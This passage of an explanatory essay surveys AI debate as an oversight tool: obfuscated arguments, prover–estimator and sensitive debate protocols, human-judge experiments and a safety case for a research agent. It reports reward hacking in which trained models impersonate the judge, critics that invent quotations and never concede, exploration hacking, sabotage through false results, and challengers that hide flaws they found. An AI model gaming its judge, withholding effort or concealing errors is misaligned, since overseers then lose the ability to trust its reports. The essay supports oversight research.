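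The judge cannot simply distrust debaters who say "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it". The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest one's proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number, and that failing to find a mistake is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. But Barnes and Christiano could construct less obvious arguments of this kind for every physics question they studied.

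To defend a false claim *F*, a debater can pick a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then argue that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these premises is wrong, because if *A* is true, it can't imply a false claim, and if *A* is false, the first premise fails. The debater can keep splitting premises in this way until it has many plausible claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which one.

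Honest arguments can look much the same. One honest argument that the team wrote out already had about 30 claims when the debaters had expanded less than half of it. To side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a detail of physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

So a challenger's silence may be very weak evidence that the agent's case is sound. Suppose the agent's case for the deletion has 1,000 steps, and the engineer thinks it equally likely that all are sound and that exactly one is wrong. If the challenger can examine only 20 of them and reports no mistake, the chance of a mistake falls only from 50% to 49.5%.

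In theory, debate can do more than this. Irving and his colleagues showed that a judge who reads only a short debate can decide questions whose full solutions would take far too long to read. (Formally, the judge can decide any question in the class PSPACE, or in the larger class NEXP with cross-examination.) But the proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which can always find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, one can essentially trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a single mistake, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many mistakes.

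### Prover–estimator debate

A newer protocol, published in 2025, changes who has to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, never has to say which claim is wrong, only how likely each one is to be true. It goes like this:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
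2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. This fixes a probability for each sub-claim and for the claim they support.
4. If the new probability for the main claim differs from the old one in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
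5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At a fixed depth, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probability, and the last points depend on that.

Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of a number into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor, when one of them does. The estimator doesn't know which. It can assign each of the ten claims a 90% probability of being true and also say that exactly one is false, so the conclusion has a probability of zero. To win points, the prover has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If it bets that a given claim is more than 90% likely, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average gain of zero. Since the prover can't find the flaw either, it gains nothing on average from the obfuscated argument.

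Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. An honest prover can guarantee itself a positive average score against any estimator if it can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is stable in a sense explained below. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average score low without using much more computing power than the prover has.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't protect the engineer on any particular deletion. The estimator's effort grows by a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a round. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and over a billion for ten. The proof that a good estimator exists uses a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

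### Why the argument has to be stable

An argument is stable if slight doubts about its sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, it is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an *ε* chance of switching between true and false, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of switching.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. At least a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. So if each favourable study has less than a 25% chance of being wrong, the majority has some chance of holding, and the argument is stable with *ρ* = 4. An argument that needs every one of 20 sub-claims to be true is much less stable, with *ρ* = 20.

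Stability protects honest provers from estimators that spread their error across many claims. Suppose an agent correctly argues that a deletion is safe because 20 conditions hold. For example, the backup job finished, the disk is readable and the restore script works. A dishonest estimator could give each condition a 5% chance of being false and claim that exactly one is false. The conclusion would then have a probability of zero, even though the estimate for each condition is off by only five points. The prover can't win enough by correcting one estimate to make up for the loss.

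The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe, because it tends to reject unstable arguments whether they are true or false. That tendency is appropriate for a deletion that nobody can undo. It would be a nuisance for an overseer whose agents mostly give arguments whose parts all depend on each other, as technical arguments often do.

(Getting the definition right was not easy. An earlier preprint had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three of the present authors found the mistake and repaired it.)

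In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The challenger can reply to an argument in two ways, neither of which requires it to know where the flaw is. It can show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses immediately, or it can draw one sub-claim at random, with probabilities chosen to suit the argument, and continue the debate on that sub-claim.

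Suppose the prover claims that two thirds of 99 papers support a conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least about a quarter of the papers it cites must not support the conclusion, so checking one of them at random catches the prover about one time in four. If the prover instead claims that 50 of the 99 support the conclusion, a single paper that doesn't would overturn the majority, and the challenger can reject the argument as too sensitive.

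With *d* levels of argument, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. For *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so about 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability. Checking every final claim would require 99³ checks, or about 970,000. Unlike the older guarantee, this one holds for each individual question.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions without examining how they reach them. Cleverer rules for the debaters therefore won't remove the limit.

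The result gives the engineer a reason to choose carefully which claim she asks the agent to defend. "None of the 40,000 deletions is wrong" is hard to test by sampling, because a single bad record makes it false and a random draw has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of finding that record. "Fewer than 400 are wrong" is much easier to test. If it is false, each draw has at least a 1% chance of hitting a bad record, and about 300 draws would find one with 95% probability. She would have to decide whether the weaker claim is enough for her purposes.

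### Does debate help people judge?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these recent experiments on human judges, with 507 participants. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or consulted a single copy that argued for one side, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

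| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Groups of people, debate and vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

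For people, the three gains from debate are statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 each) but modest. People who read a debate were still wrong in 42% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. The debate group's accuracy also started further below 50% than that of the group with a single adviser, which left it more room to improve.

Very confident judges were correct more often, though. Of the judges who read debates, 61.3% were correct overall, compared with 75.0% of the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could reasonably act on a debate only when it leaves her very sure, and treat other debates as undecided.

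The AI judges gave mixed results. The rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were significant, but the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite significant (*p* = 0.068). Gemma, a small model, did worse than chance after reading the debates.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, and objections sometimes disappeared because the objector gave way to the majority, not because anyone had answered them. This matters for a rule that waits for objections to disappear. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. When these panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, the pattern reversed, and discussion helped.

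The judge's own ability seems to matter a good deal. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. According to other researchers' summaries, their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, since a critic has to spot a mistake before it can point it out.

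### What happens when debaters train to win

A debater trained to win may behave quite differently from one only told to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, another argued that it was wrong, and a weaker model judged. Reward hacking means earning a high score from the judge without doing the task well, and RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the score.

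Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all of them did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined.

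With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more. When the right answers are unknown, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

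But in early trials without a word limit, the critics learned to write longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and arithmetic errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first debater reply offset much of this harm.

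The critics also changed in a way that affects the stopping rule more directly. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but later they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. A critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that its opponent didn't get, so conceding never increased its reward. An overseer who waited for such a critic to run out of objections would never approve anything. A penalty for each objection might restore the incentive to concede, though Kenton and colleagues did not test one. Preliminary versions that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic.

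Other experiments also had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training also improved solutions, but critics learned to win with spurious objections. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, generated many candidate arguments and kept the ones the judge rated highest, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Longer debates made the judge harder to exploit, but improving both sides helped no more than improving one against a fixed critic. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* implements prover–estimator debate with trained models and reports misaligned incentives even though the rewards matched the theory.

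Most of these tasks, such as mathematics and code, have answers that somebody can check. Overseers would need debate most on tasks where no such check exists, and we have much less evidence about those.

### What must hold for the rule to be safe

Buhl and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It makes four main claims:

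- **The debaters play well.** Training must have taught them close to the best strategies available. In particular, they must not hold back good arguments during training to keep them from being reinforced, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking.
- **Playing well means being right.** Obfuscated arguments must not win, the arguments that matter must be stable, and human judges must not make systematic mistakes that a debater could exploit.
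- **The system stays honest in use.** Debates and training continue after release, so that new kinds of task don't gradually make the system less accurate.
- **A few mistakes are tolerable.** No small number of wrong answers can cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. They don't know how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back, and they expect human error to be among the hardest problems. They also note that prover–estimator debate lacks cross-examination, so a debater might use one word in two senses without being caught.

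The engineer's problem fails the last condition outright if the deletion is permanent. In the safety case, the agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that its developers regularly reset. The engineer could move closer to that setup with a month of soft deletion, which would let her reverse a mistake the debate missed.

For the other conditions, she has to know why the challenger has stopped objecting. There may be no flaw, the challenger may have been unable to search far enough to find one, or it may have found one and not reported it. She can partly test for this by planting errors in copies of old batches and counting how many the challenger reports. If it reports 90% of them and raises no false alarms, its silence lowers a 4% chance of error to about 0.4%, but if it reports only 10%, the chance falls only to 3.6%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones,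 and the challenger must not be able to tell which are planted. If she plants only misspelt names and blank fields, she still won't know whether it would have reported the twins, even if it catches every planted error.
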